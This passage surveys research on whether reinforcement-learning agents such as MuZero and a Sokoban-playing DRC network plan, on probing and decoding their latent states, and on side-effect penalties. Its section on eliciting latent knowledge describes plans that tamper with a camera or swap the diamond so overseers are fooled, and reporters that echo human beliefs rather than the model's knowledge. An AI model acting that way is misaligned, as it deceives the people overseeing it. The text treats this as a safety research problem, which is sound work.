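Other results suggest that the model also helps as a simulator. In Hamrick and colleagues' experiments, agents did much better when the search used to compute their training targets looked more than one step ahead. The agents limited to one step also learned a model, so a more powerful representation can't easily explain the difference. The results of longer searches in Go are also hard to explain if the model contributes nothing as a simulator. In some tasks, then, the model both improves the representation and serves as a simulator, and how much each role contributes varies.

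The two readings are compatible. A deep network could carry out a simulation in its layers even if its designers never gave it an explicit model. The best evidence for this comes from agents that learn without an explicit model.

### Agents that behave as if they plan

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) built an agent with no explicit model and no search procedure. They tested it mainly on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable.

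The network, called DRC, has a memory laid out as a grid that matches the board. It updates this memory several times before each move (in the main version, three layers update three times), then outputs a policy and a value. Guez and colleagues trained it with an ordinary model-free method.

They looked for signs of planning in the agent's behaviour rather than defining planning by its mechanism, because a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly would have the same foresight without any explicit look-ahead. The three signs were that the agent copes with new situations, learns from limited data and makes good use of extra thinking time.

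The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar Sokoban levels that each network solved. I2A simulates 15 steps ahead with a learned model. The value iteration network and ATreeC, a close relative of TreeQN, have planning built into their structure.

| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| Large image-processing network (ResNet) | 14% | 96% |
| Simpler image-processing network | 25% | 92% |
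| I2A | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | 12% | 56% |

Strikingly, the networks designed for planning did worst, apart from one without a grid-shaped memory. The exact gaps are uncertain because Guez and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, and I2A's designers had reported 90% under somewhat different conditions.

DRC, trained on levels with four boxes, also worked on levels with seven. Its success rate fell by only 3.5%, compared with a reported drop of 34% for I2A. Trained DRC agents solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels when they had to stand still for up to ten steps at the start. A simpler recurrent network did not improve with the delay.

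Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels. A larger DRC network solved 80% of them in less than 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94% but took 10 hours.

Behaviour alone can't show how DRC does this. Godfrey-Smith describes a similar problem in research on animals. An animal that repeats a rewarded action may have learned that the action brings a reward, or only that the experience of performing it predicts food, and many experiments fit both descriptions. Similarly, an agent that improves with extra time could be comparing plans or running some other computation that takes several rounds to settle.

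### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a DRC agent they had trained on 250 million steps of Sokoban, using 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition doesn't require a separate model.

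They first tested whether the network's memory contained plans. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict two directions for each square from the 32 numbers that one layer of the memory holds for it. One was the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did. The other was the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes had only 160 parameters, so they could hardly have solved a puzzle themselves. They did far better than similar probes that received the board instead of the memory. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

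The plans changed as the network computed. In some of the examples Bush and colleagues show, a path grows forward from a box or backward from a target. In others, the network replaces a short but blocked route with a longer one that works. When they made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more updates, the decoded plans became better predictions of what the agent did afterwards.

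To find out whether the plans affect behaviour, they changed them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. A probe has a list of weights *w* for each possible answer, such as "never" for a square that the agent won't enter again. Adding these weights to the memory *m* for a square,

m′ = m + w,

should make the network treat that answer as part of its plan. Bush and colleagues wrote "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. They counted a trial as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size. They used 200 levels for the agent's own path and another 200 for the route of a box.

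| What they changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than the agent's behaviour, because it shows that the decoded plans help cause the moves. Some of the effect may come from blocking the short route square by square rather than from changing a plan. But the researchers marked only the beginning of the long route, so the network had to supply the rest. In their examples, the decoded plan changed accordingly.

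The evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker. It comes mainly from examples in which the network replaced one route with another, and these examples don't show what it predicted about the route it dropped. The network's memory also has the same layout as the board, which suits Sokoban particularly well. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a ResNet and in a simplified Pac-Man game too, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

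Two other papers study networks of the same design. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) measures how many more levels an agent solves when it gets eight extra steps to think. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent no longer needed the extra time there. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how parts of such a network represent and extend a plan.

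The Sokoban agent thus meets the structure test, whereas MuZero's training doesn't guarantee that MuZero does. Squares in the Sokoban agent's memory correspond to squares on the board, and disturbing this correspondence changes what the agent does. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's account and Shea's both require this kind of evidence. An agent can therefore plan without a separate model, and having one doesn't by itself establish that the agent has an inner world. Richens and colleagues' theorem can't establish this either, since it shows only what an observer can infer from an agent's choices.

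But MuZero does better on counterfactual actions. The paths in the Sokoban network show only what the agent is going to do and where the boxes will go as a result, not what would happen if it did something else. With MuZero's dynamics function, anyone can enter a different action and read the predicted reward and value, even if the accompanying latent state is unreadable.

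## What can be read from the model's internal states?

Anyone can read much of MuZero's planning by printing its search tree, which stores a policy prior, a visit count, a predicted reward and an average value for every action at every node. The latent states are harder to read because their numbers have no specified meaning.

### Replaying a plan

The connections between the nodes are the agent's real actions. An observer can start at the root and follow the most visited action at each node to find the line of play that the search favours. In a board game, this line includes the opponent's expected replies. With a simulator of the environment, the observer can replay the line and see the resulting positions.

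In Gomoku, the first player to get five stones in a row wins. Suppose that the search favours a line of three moves, by Black, White and Black, and that the last node's value is close to a certain win for Black. The observer can check this value by replaying the moves on a board, without understanding any of the latent states. The replay might end with five black stones in a row, in which case the value is right. It might show that White ignored an obvious threat, so that the value depends on a reply no good opponent would make. The third move might even fall on an occupied point, since MuZero doesn't rule out illegal moves below the root.

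Such lines can also help people learn from a program. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and turned them into puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. The grandmasters received part of the program's search tree as an explanation.

Only the first action in a line is a decision, because MuZero searches again after every real move. The later actions rest on less evidence. Suppose 600 of 800 simulations try the first move, 300 of those continue with the favoured reply, and 100 of those continue with the move after that. The sixth move may then depend on only a handful of simulations. Replaying the line in a simulator shows only one of many possible outcomes if the game has dice, and no exact simulator exists for a robot in a kitchen.

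A replay shows what the environment would do, which may differ from what the model represents. The model of the grid with diagonal moves could produce a sensible list of actions while its latent states represented a path through cells that the agent can't reach. An observer has to read the latent states to detect that.

### Two paths for the same run

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained versions of MuZero whose latent states were small enough to plot. Their main example was Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The real state is two numbers, the car's position and velocity. The latent state had four numbers, which they reduced to three with principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

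In the plots, the latent states kept much of the layout of the real states, with some regions stretched and others compressed, although MuZero never had to reconstruct the real states. Real states with very different values often have similar positions and velocities, even though the car needs many steps to get from one to the other. These states were far apart in the latent space.

De Vries and colleagues then took a successful run and computed its latent states in two ways. They encoded every real observation, and they also encoded only the first one and applied the dynamics function to the actions that followed:

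encoded: h(o₀), h(o₁), h(o₂), …

simulated: h(o₀), g(h(o₀), a₀), g(g(h(o₀), a₀), a₁), …

The paths of encoded and simulated states started at the same point and described the same run, but they soon separated, and the simulated states occupied a different region of the latent space. This happened repeatedly in different experiments. MuZero's loss allows this, as explained earlier, but it makes the states harder to interpret. A translation that works for encoded states may fail for simulated ones, and every state below the root of the search tree is simulated.

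De Vries and colleagues tried two additional losses to keep the paths together. The first is a form of latent prediction, with the encoded state as a fixed target. The second adds observation prediction through a decoder. Neither helped in cart-pole, which MuZero solved in about 75% of runs. Both sped up learning in Mountain Car, where the agent gets no useful reward signal until it reaches the goal. The first sped it up more, but every version ended up equally good.

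The simulated states can be useful even when their path separates from that of the encoded states. In another test, the agents received real observations only at fixed intervals and relied on the model in between. All versions still solved Mountain Car with one observation every ten steps, although training had unrolled the model for only three. This included ordinary MuZero, whose simulated states lay far from the encoded ones. One version with the first additional loss kept solving the task with up to 200 steps between observations, the maximum length of an episode. De Vries and colleagues ran this test only once per version, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

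### Turning latent states into boards and screens

A latent state with thousands of numbers can't be plotted directly the way one with four can, so *Demystifying MuZero Planning* uses a decoder for Go on a 9-by-9 board, Gomoku and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The researchers trained the decoder together with the agent, so training on the decoder's errors also changed the latent states. For the Atari games, they added a consistency loss.

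They first checked whether the decoder affected how well the agents played. The table gives Elo ratings for the board games and average scores for the Atari games. Elo is a rating scale from chess, on which a lead of 89 points corresponds to winning about five games in eight.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (9 by 9) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 358.9 | 383.2 |
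| Ms. Pacman | 4,528.7 | 3,732.8 |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The researchers conclude that the decoder makes no significant difference overall. The 21% gap in Ms. Pacman isn't small, but each figure comes from one trained agent. Eight Go agents with different weights for the decoder and consistency losses had ratings from 919 to 1,131, with no clear trend, so a gap of 89 points could easily be due to chance.

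A decoder reconstructed board positions and Atari screens from the model's encoded states. For situations from late in training, it put the stones in the board games in the right places. It also got most outlines in the Atari games right, but it left out the ball in Breakout and blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. It did worse on situations from early in training, which the finished agent no longer encountered. There it drew faint stones on empty points, and bricks, ghosts and the ball in Pong blurred or disappeared.

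Pictures decoded from simulated states got worse the further ahead the model simulated. Go and Gomoku boards stayed clear for a few steps but were blurred after 20. In the Atari games, errors appeared sooner, especially in small moving objects and the score display. The researchers also simulated whole games from the first observation to the last. In the board games, the decoded positions roughly followed the real game throughout. In the Atari games, they stayed close only when the model restarted from a real observation five steps earlier, which is the number of steps it was unrolled in training.

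### Moves after the game is over

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* shows a Gomoku agent's search tree in which each node pairs the real board after the same moves with the board decoded from the latent state. The two boards agree for legal positions, but the decoded board is blurred for impossible ones, such as a position after a move to an occupied point.

Some branches of the search continue after Black has won. In one of them, White also completes five in a row, which would be a win if the game were still in progress, but the predicted value still favours Black. Nodes past the end of the game become more common late in a game and in larger searches, because the search runs out of legal moves to try.

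To test this more widely, the researchers simulated 500 games from the first position to the last and for 100 steps beyond it. The predicted values matched the result for about ten steps after the end, which is the effect that MuZero's training on finished games is meant to have. The decoder shows that the model's internal state can retain the result while losing information about the board position, so a blurred decoded image doesn't imply a wrong value.

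### Errors that cancel out

The search averages the values of many nodes, so it can tolerate errors in single predictions. If the true value of an action is μ and the prediction in simulation *i* is off by δᵢ, the average over *n* simulations is

μ + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n.

Suppose the true value is 0.5 and four predictions are 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3. Their errors cancel, so the average is 0.5. If all four predictions were instead too high by 0.2, the average would also be too high by 0.2, and more simulations wouldn't correct it.

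*Demystifying MuZero Planning* finds that errors cancel in this way in Go, where averaging over 15 or 30 simulated steps made the error much smaller. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at about 0.2. In Pong, averaging made no difference, apparently because the errors were all in the same direction. The errors did stay within a narrow range.

These measurements compare the value of each simulated state with the network's own value for the real observation, so a mistake that affects both in the same way doesn't show up. The paper also gives a mathematical argument that the search still converges on the best action, which assumes that the average error shrinks towards zero. The measurements only partly support that assumption, so the argument explains how a search could tolerate a faulty model but doesn't prove that MuZero's search does.

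The effect of longer searches fits this account. In Go and Gomoku, the agents played better the more simulations they ran. Pong scores stayed the same, since the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell when the agent ran thousands of simulations per move. The researchers suggest, as Hamrick and colleagues did for a similar decline, that errors accumulated over the longer simulated paths.

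### What the decoder itself contributes

A decoder trained together with the agent changes the model it is meant to reveal. Its loss trains the latent states to keep every stone and brick, including any that an ordinary MuZero agent might drop. The clear decoded Go boards therefore show that a MuZero model can carry the whole position and still play well, but not that a model trained without a decoder does so.

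The same paper contains good evidence of this in Breakout, where the quality of the decoded pictures depended more on the training losses than on how well the agent played. When the researchers gave the decoder loss a weight of 15 or less, most of the pictures were wrong. At 25 or more they were much better, and the consistency loss made them clearer still. Scores didn't follow the same pattern. The highest, 384, came from an agent with a decoder weight of 1, while the agent the researchers chose for their analysis, with a weight of 25, scored 359.

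A decoder can also draw things that the latent state doesn't contain. In the paddle game, a good player keeps the paddle under the ball, so in recordings of good play the ball is nearly always above the paddle. A decoder trained on these recordings could put the ball in roughly the right column even if the latent state contained only the paddle's position. An observer could test for this by decoding situations in which the paddle is far from the ball. This may partly explain why the decoded pictures in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* are poorer for unfamiliar situations.

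Conversely, the latent state may contain a detail that is missing from the decoder's picture. An agent that scores over 350 in Breakout must respond to the ball in some way, even though the decoder didn't draw it. The ball may be too small to matter much to the decoder's loss.

Training the decoder afterwards, on a network that no longer changes, avoids the first problem. *LeWorldModel* (2026) does this for a model that learns by predicting latent states, and the decoder recovers the visual scene although the model was never trained to reconstruct it. Anand and colleagues' decoder for MuZero in the game Chaser was also trained this way. Such a decoder can still fill in details that usually accompany what the model's state encodes.

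### Probes and the controls they need

A probe is a simpler tool than a decoder. It tests for one piece of information at a time, and its training leaves the network unchanged. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. Their concepts ranged from having two bishops on different-coloured squares to the complete evaluation of a position by Stockfish, a conventional chess program. For each concept, layer and stage of training, they fitted a linear formula

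concept ≈ w · z + b,

where *z* is the layer's output of 16,384 numbers, *w* a list of weights and *b* a constant. A penalty on the weights kept most of them at zero. They used positions from human games and tested each probe on positions that it had not been trained on.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. The network receives the board as its input, so a probe can be expected to find a bishop in its layers. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained a second set of probes on the input itself. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's layers than from the board, which indicates that the network had computed something relevant to them. A network can't add information about the board, but it can put the information in its input into a form that a simple formula can use. They also trained probes to predict random numbers instead of concepts, to see how much a probe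 could fit by chance.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) probes language models while they play strategic games and compares the probes with a simple formula that uses only the observable facts of the game. The formula predicted the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did, so the probe's success there shows little about the model. For the opponent's type, the formula did no better than chance, while the probe did much better.

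MuZero's simulated states need a slightly different comparison. The model receives the current board and the imagined moves but not the resulting board. In a game without chance, though, the resulting board can be worked out from the current board and the moves. A fair control would give the probe only those two inputs, to test how much the dynamics function has computed. An untrained network is another useful control, because even random layers pass on much of their input.

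*Before We Adapt* (2026) tests whether a probe trained on latent states from one room still works in others. It uses TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2. How much information the probes could recover, and how reliably, depended on the form of the observations and on the room.

AlphaZero has no dynamics function, so the chess probes concern only how a network represents real positions. McGrath and colleagues also stress that their method measures correlation, not causation. A probe may therefore find information that has no effect on the network's moves. Ruling that out requires an intervention, like the one Bush and colleagues made in the Sokoban agent's memory.

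### Probes of MuZero and TD-MPC2

Haile (2026), in *SkyNet*, probed a standard MuZero agent in Skyjo, a card game in which players try to end up with low cards and many cards lie face down. The probes were linear and used 44,179 decisions from 150 games. Haile measured their success with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean),

which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a probe no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The number of face-down cards had an R² of 0.75 and the sum of the visible cards 0.48. For the sum of the face-down cards, R² was not above zero. A modified agent that also learned to predict the winner and the players' ranks reached 0.08 for its own hidden cards and 0.17 for the opponent's.

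Haile reports no comparison with the raw input or with shuffled labels, which makes the results hard to interpret. The input marks which cards are face down, so recovering their number is a modest achievement. The failure to predict their sum is more surprising. The average card in the deck is worth about 5, so six face-down cards should add up to roughly 30 and two to roughly 10. A probe that can recover the number of face-down cards should therefore be able to predict some of the variation in their sum. The failure may be due to the probe or the data rather than to the agent.

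TD-MPC2 has been studied more carefully, although it isn't purely value equivalent because it also predicts latent states. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested TD-MPC2, DreamerV3 and the model from *LeWorldModel* on three simple control tasks. Probes recovered positions well, and in most conditions their errors were at most 7% of those from a control trained on shuffled targets. Velocity errors ranged from 3% to 22% of the control's and were larger when the models learned from images.

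Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also compared simulated latent states with encoded ones, again using R². In cart-pole, TD-MPC2 scored 97% after ten steps when it received the physical state directly, but only 30% when it received images. Supplying the true velocities with the images raised this to 81%. The agents trained on rewards could still solve their tasks even when their simulated states were very inaccurate. The two researchers suggest that the policy and value networks may make up for the errors.

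Probing encoded states can't reveal a faulty dynamics function. In another of their experiments, an agent planned with the true cart-pole simulator, but with noise added to each simulated step. The agent's reward fell, yet a probe on the encoded states still recovered the physical state perfectly, because the noise affected only the steps between states.

Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined the simulated steps directly in *Recovered or Memorized?*. They trained 35 TD-MPC2 models to swing up a pendulum and fitted a linear map from latent states to observations. For comparison, they used an untrained network and a "memorizer" that looked up the most similar stored observation. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the real path and 0 is an error as large as the movement itself, the standard model scored 0.58 over ten steps and the memorizer 0.28. The trained models were reliably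 better in two of seven settings at five steps, six at ten steps and none at 25.

They then changed the latent state in directions that mattered for the encoder, let the model run on, and compared its response with the simulator's response to the corresponding change:

relative error = ‖model's response − simulator's response‖ / ‖simulator's response‖.

After ten steps, the average relative error was between 1.29 and 1.61, depending on the setting, which is worse than the error of 1 for a model that didn't respond at all. The models may still encode the pendulum's dynamics. Francisco and colleagues note that a linear map could miss dynamics that the model encodes nonlinearly or outside the directions they changed.

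Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, had more success with two models that predict observations in Breakout and Pong. Linear probes recovered the positions of objects, and shifting the internal states along the probes' directions changed the models' predictions accordingly. But *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) warns that a probe may recover a physical quantity that has no effect on a model's forecasts, and that forecasts may depend on a quantity that no linear probe can recover.

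In MuZero, an observer could judge an intervention by its effect on the predicted value and the policy, which are readable without a probe. In the paddle game, the observer could shift a latent state in the direction that a probe associates with the ball being further left, then check whether the value and policy change as they do when the ball really is further left. If the probe is accurate but neither output changes, the probe has found information that the network carries but doesn't use in that state.

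## What can the model not report, however well it is read?

A probe may fail to recover information from the latent state because the state stores it in a form the probe can't read, or because the state doesn't contain it. A better probe can help only in the first case.

Suppose two numbers in a latent state, *x* and *y*, are each always 1 or −1, and a vase in the room is intact when they are equal and broken when they differ. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear formula for the vase gives the same prediction for all four. A linear probe of the kind used on AlphaZero therefore cannot detect whether the vase is intact, although a probe that multiplies *x* and *y* is right every time.

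Now suppose that the latent state is the same whether the vase is intact or broken. A decoder *d* receives only the latent state, so for any two observations,

if h(o₁) = h(o₂), then d(h(o₁)) = d(h(o₂)).

No decoder can then tell the two situations apart, however large it is or however long someone trains it.

### A vase on the shortest route

The vase comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, who describe an agent that has to cross a room quickly and would break a vase on the shortest path. To put numbers on it, let a robot earn 1 for reaching its goal and nothing for anything else, with γ at 0.9. A three-step route breaks the vase on the second step, and a four-step route spares it. The values are

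short route: 0.9² × 1 = 0.81

long route: 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729.

Breaking the vase doesn't slow the robot down or reduce its reward. A model whose latent state contains only the robot's position therefore gets both values right, along with every reward and the best move in each cell, so training with MuZero's loss would not correct it. The robot takes the short route, as it would if it planned with a perfect model of the room, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. But only the perfect model would let an observer find out what will happen to the vase.

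Suppose the robot breaks the vase and walks back to where it started. Its latent state is the same as before it set out, so a decoder draws the same picture. When the robot is past where the vase stood, a decoder might fill in fragments on the floor even if someone had removed the vase beforehand, much as it might fill in the ball in the paddle game.

This model is inferred from theory, not found in a trained agent. It follows from the theorem by Grimm and colleagues that a properly equivalent model may give irrelevant features any dynamics.

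*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves a related result for agents that learn values without a model. In its example, an agent can first go up or down, and can go on to earn a reward of 2 either way. Both actions have a value of 2, so the values don't show which future states the agent expects to visit. The proof depends on this tie between two best policies. MuZero's search tree would resolve the tie, since it lists the actions in the plan, but it wouldn't show what those actions do to a vase.

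### Adding a second prediction

Now let the model also predict a signal that is 1 after each step while the vase stands and 0 once it is broken. The discounted totals on the way to the goal are

short route: 1 + 0 + 0 = 1

long route: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439.

The robot's position is no longer enough to make these predictions. If the robot breaks the vase and returns to its starting cell, the signal there is 0 instead of 1, so the model needs different latent states for the broken and intact vase. An observer can tell from the predicted signal whether the vase is broken, without using a decoder.

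Predicting the signal doesn't change the robot's choice, because planning still maximises the reward. To change the choice, the designer has to subtract a penalty *p* from the reward when the robot breaks the vase. The short route is then worth 0.81 − 0.9 × *p*, and the robot takes the long route if *p* is more than 0.09.

The new signal also carries no information about a rug or a cup. If the room contains a hundred vases and the signal is 1 only while all of them are intact, the model needn't distinguish one broken vase from a hundred.

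What a model learns to predict limits what is guaranteed to be readable from it. If the robot's model is accurate, its value shows how far away the goal is, since 0.81 can only mean three steps. The value doesn't determine the state of the vase, so even an accurate model may not show it.

A trained network may still keep more information than its training objective requires. MuZero's representation function receives the whole screen, and the loss puts little pressure on it to discard information about a vase. A probe might well find the vase in the latent state at the root of the search tree. The probe is less likely to find the vase several simulated steps later, since MuZero's predicted states in Chaser lost even the player's position.

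One could test for this by encoding two screens that differ only in the vase and simulating the same actions from both. If the latent states become identical, the information about the vase is gone; otherwise some trace of it remains, even if no probe has found it yet.

### Measuring side effects

Researchers call damage like the broken vase a negative side effect. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, give the example of an agent that pushes a box over a rug and dirties it. They point out that an agent's model may include only features related to its task, which can prevent the agent from learning to avoid the damage even with human feedback. They discuss models that designers specify, but the same problem arises if a learned model omits the rug.

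Several methods penalise side effects without a list of things to protect. Krakovna and colleagues measure which states the agent can still reach. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

R(x; y) = max E[ γᴺ ],

where *N* is the number of steps from *x* to *y* and the maximum is over all policies. This is the value of *x* for an agent whose only reward is 1 for reaching *y*. Their measure, relative reachability, compares the current state with a baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action:

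penalty = average over all *y* of max( R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0 ).

Suppose the room has 10 cells and the robot can walk from any cell to any other. With the vase either standing or broken, there are 20 states. Without discounting, breaking the vase makes the 10 states with an intact vase unreachable, so the penalty is 10/20 = 0.5. The long route has a penalty of 0. With two vases there are 40 states, and breaking both at once has a penalty of 0.75. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the robot can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 however many vases are broken.

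The agent multiplies the penalty by a weight β and subtracts the result from its reward. In this example, the robot takes the long route if β is above 0.18. An agent whose task is to make an omelette can still break eggs if the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

The model that contains only positions has 10 states, and all of them remain reachable after the vase breaks. If the agent computes this penalty with that model, the penalty is 0 and the short route looks harmless. This is also an inference, but it follows directly from the formula.

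Penalizing delayed damage requires even more from the model. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase may fall off two steps later. To include this in the penalty, Krakovna and colleagues simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, both with and without its last action. The model must therefore represent the belt and accurately predict what happens when the agent does nothing. A model like MuZero's could be unreliable here, since its errors tend to be larger for actions the agent rarely takes.

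Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachability with the values of other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards and penalises any action that changes how much of them it could earn:

penalty = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing) |,

where *Qᵢ* is the value of an action under auxiliary reward *i*. The rewards can be random. Five were enough in their small grid worlds, although none had anything to do with the side effect. A random reward almost always gives different amounts for a standing and a broken vase, so a model that predicts its value has to track the vase. The auxiliary rewards thus do the same job as the second signal. But the planning agents in these tests had perfect models, so the results don't show how the method would work with a learned model that leaves things out.

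*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The task reward ignores green cells, and the side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs them. The auxiliary reward came from a network trained on 100,000 steps of random exploration to compress each observation into one number. The table compares the agent with an ordinary model-free agent without the penalty.

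| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

The task reward contained no information about the green cells, so the agent could learn to spare them only through the auxiliary reward, which came from observations. Surprisingly, a single number was enough for this to work, which the paper explains by saying that destroying patterns makes many goals harder at once. When a random formula replaced the learned compression, the method did about as well on the task with new cells but reduced side effects only slightly on the other tasks.

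These penalties are hard to tune. When the penalty's weight was high, the SafeLife agent stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) criticises the original method for having no principled way to choose the weight and no guarantee about how often side effects occur. It proposes adjusting the weight while the agent operates.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a well-known AI safety problem that also concerns hidden information, using the example of a vault that protects a diamond. A predictor uses camera images and a planned sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show. A search then looks for a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their videos would look good too.

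Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering, because it correctly predicted the resulting images. They want to train a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. A reporter trained on those answers might translate the predictor's internal state accurately, or it might infer what a person would believe after watching the video. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers in training, but only the one that translates the internal state reveals tampering that people can't detect.

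"Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a report from the Alignment Research Center, addresses information that is present in a model but hard to read. It covers only questions whose answer is "unambiguous and known by the model". The report has no formal definition of knowledge, but its informal criteria include that the fact matters to the training loss and that something in the model's computation tracks the fact and thereby lowers the loss. Facts about the vase meet neither criterion when the model predicts only the reward for reaching the goal, so an honest reporter would have to say that it doesn't know.

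The problem does apply to other facts about a value-equivalent model. Christiano and colleagues note that the problem carries over almost unchanged to model-free agents, or to any trained system with knowledge that lowers its loss. In the paddle game, for example, one could train a reporter to give the ball's position.

The vault can fall between the two cases. Suppose a model predicts only the rating that people give the final video, which is 1 if the diamond appears safe and 0 otherwise. To predict the rating of a plan that tampers with the camera, the model must track whatever determines whether the tampering succeeds. Once it has succeeded, though, the model can use the same latent state as for a vault with the real diamond, because both lead to a rating of 1. Information about the tampering would then be in the earlier latent states but not the later ones, so a reporter would need to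 read the earlier ones to find it. This is an inference too, since the report's main example is a model that predicts video.

A reporter may also give detailed answers that aren't based on any information. One proposal for favouring honest reporters was to reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses that state as a random seed to choose one of the stories that fit the video. Similarly, a reporter could describe the vase as intact for some latent states and broken for others, even though the model contained no information about the vase.

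### Supplying the missing information

The simplest remedy is to train the model to predict more, as with the signal for the vase. Yau and colleagues do something similar for value-based agents. Alongside the values, their agent learns a "belief map" of the states and actions it expects, with the update

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α · [ 1(s, a) + γ · H(s′, a′) − H(s, a) ],

where α is a small step size, 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 elsewhere, and *a′* is the best action in the next state. Multiplying each entry of the map by its reward and adding up the results gives the action's value. For the short route, the entries for the three steps are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Only the last step earns the reward of 1, so the value is 0.81, and the entry of 0.9 shows that the robot expects to step onto the vase.

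In blackjack, such a map showed that a poorly trained agent stopped drawing cards too early because it expected to exceed 21 more often than a well-trained agent did. The map is guaranteed to agree with the values for tables that start at zero, but not for deep networks. It also covers only the states that the designers distinguish, so if their list of states omitted the vase, the map would again omit it too.

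An extra prediction head (an added output of the network) helps only if training on its errors also changes the latent states; otherwise it is just another probe. Someone also has to think of the question in advance and collect correct answers to it. If the answers come from people watching a camera, the head learns to predict what those people believe, which is the same problem that reporters have.

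A simulator that includes the vase can replay the robot's plan without using the latent states and show that the short route breaks the vase. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) recommends more realistic simulators, along with user feedback and updates to the model while the agent operates. But a simulator can reveal only the effects its designers included.

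A separate model that predicts observations could learn from the robot's own recordings without changing how the robot plans, and no one would have to choose the questions in advance. But a small vase contributes little to an image loss, so the predicted image may omit it, as the decoder in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* omitted the ball in Breakout. If the robot never broke a vase in the recordings, the model might predict images in which the robot passes through the vase and leaves it standing. The vase may also be out of the camera's view, and even accurate images can mislead, as the vault example shows.

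Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's remedy works even if the agent's model doesn't represent the damage. The agent provides sample runs of its plan, and a person who can see the damage chooses a change to the surroundings, such as removing the rug, by weighing how much it would reduce the damage against its drawbacks. The agent then plans again, and the person reverses the change if it makes the task impossible or too slow. In the robot's case, someone could move the vase off the short route, and the robot would still reach its goal in three steps. The method is meant for damage that is undesirable but not dangerous, and it works only if the person notices the damage and can prevent it by rearranging the room.
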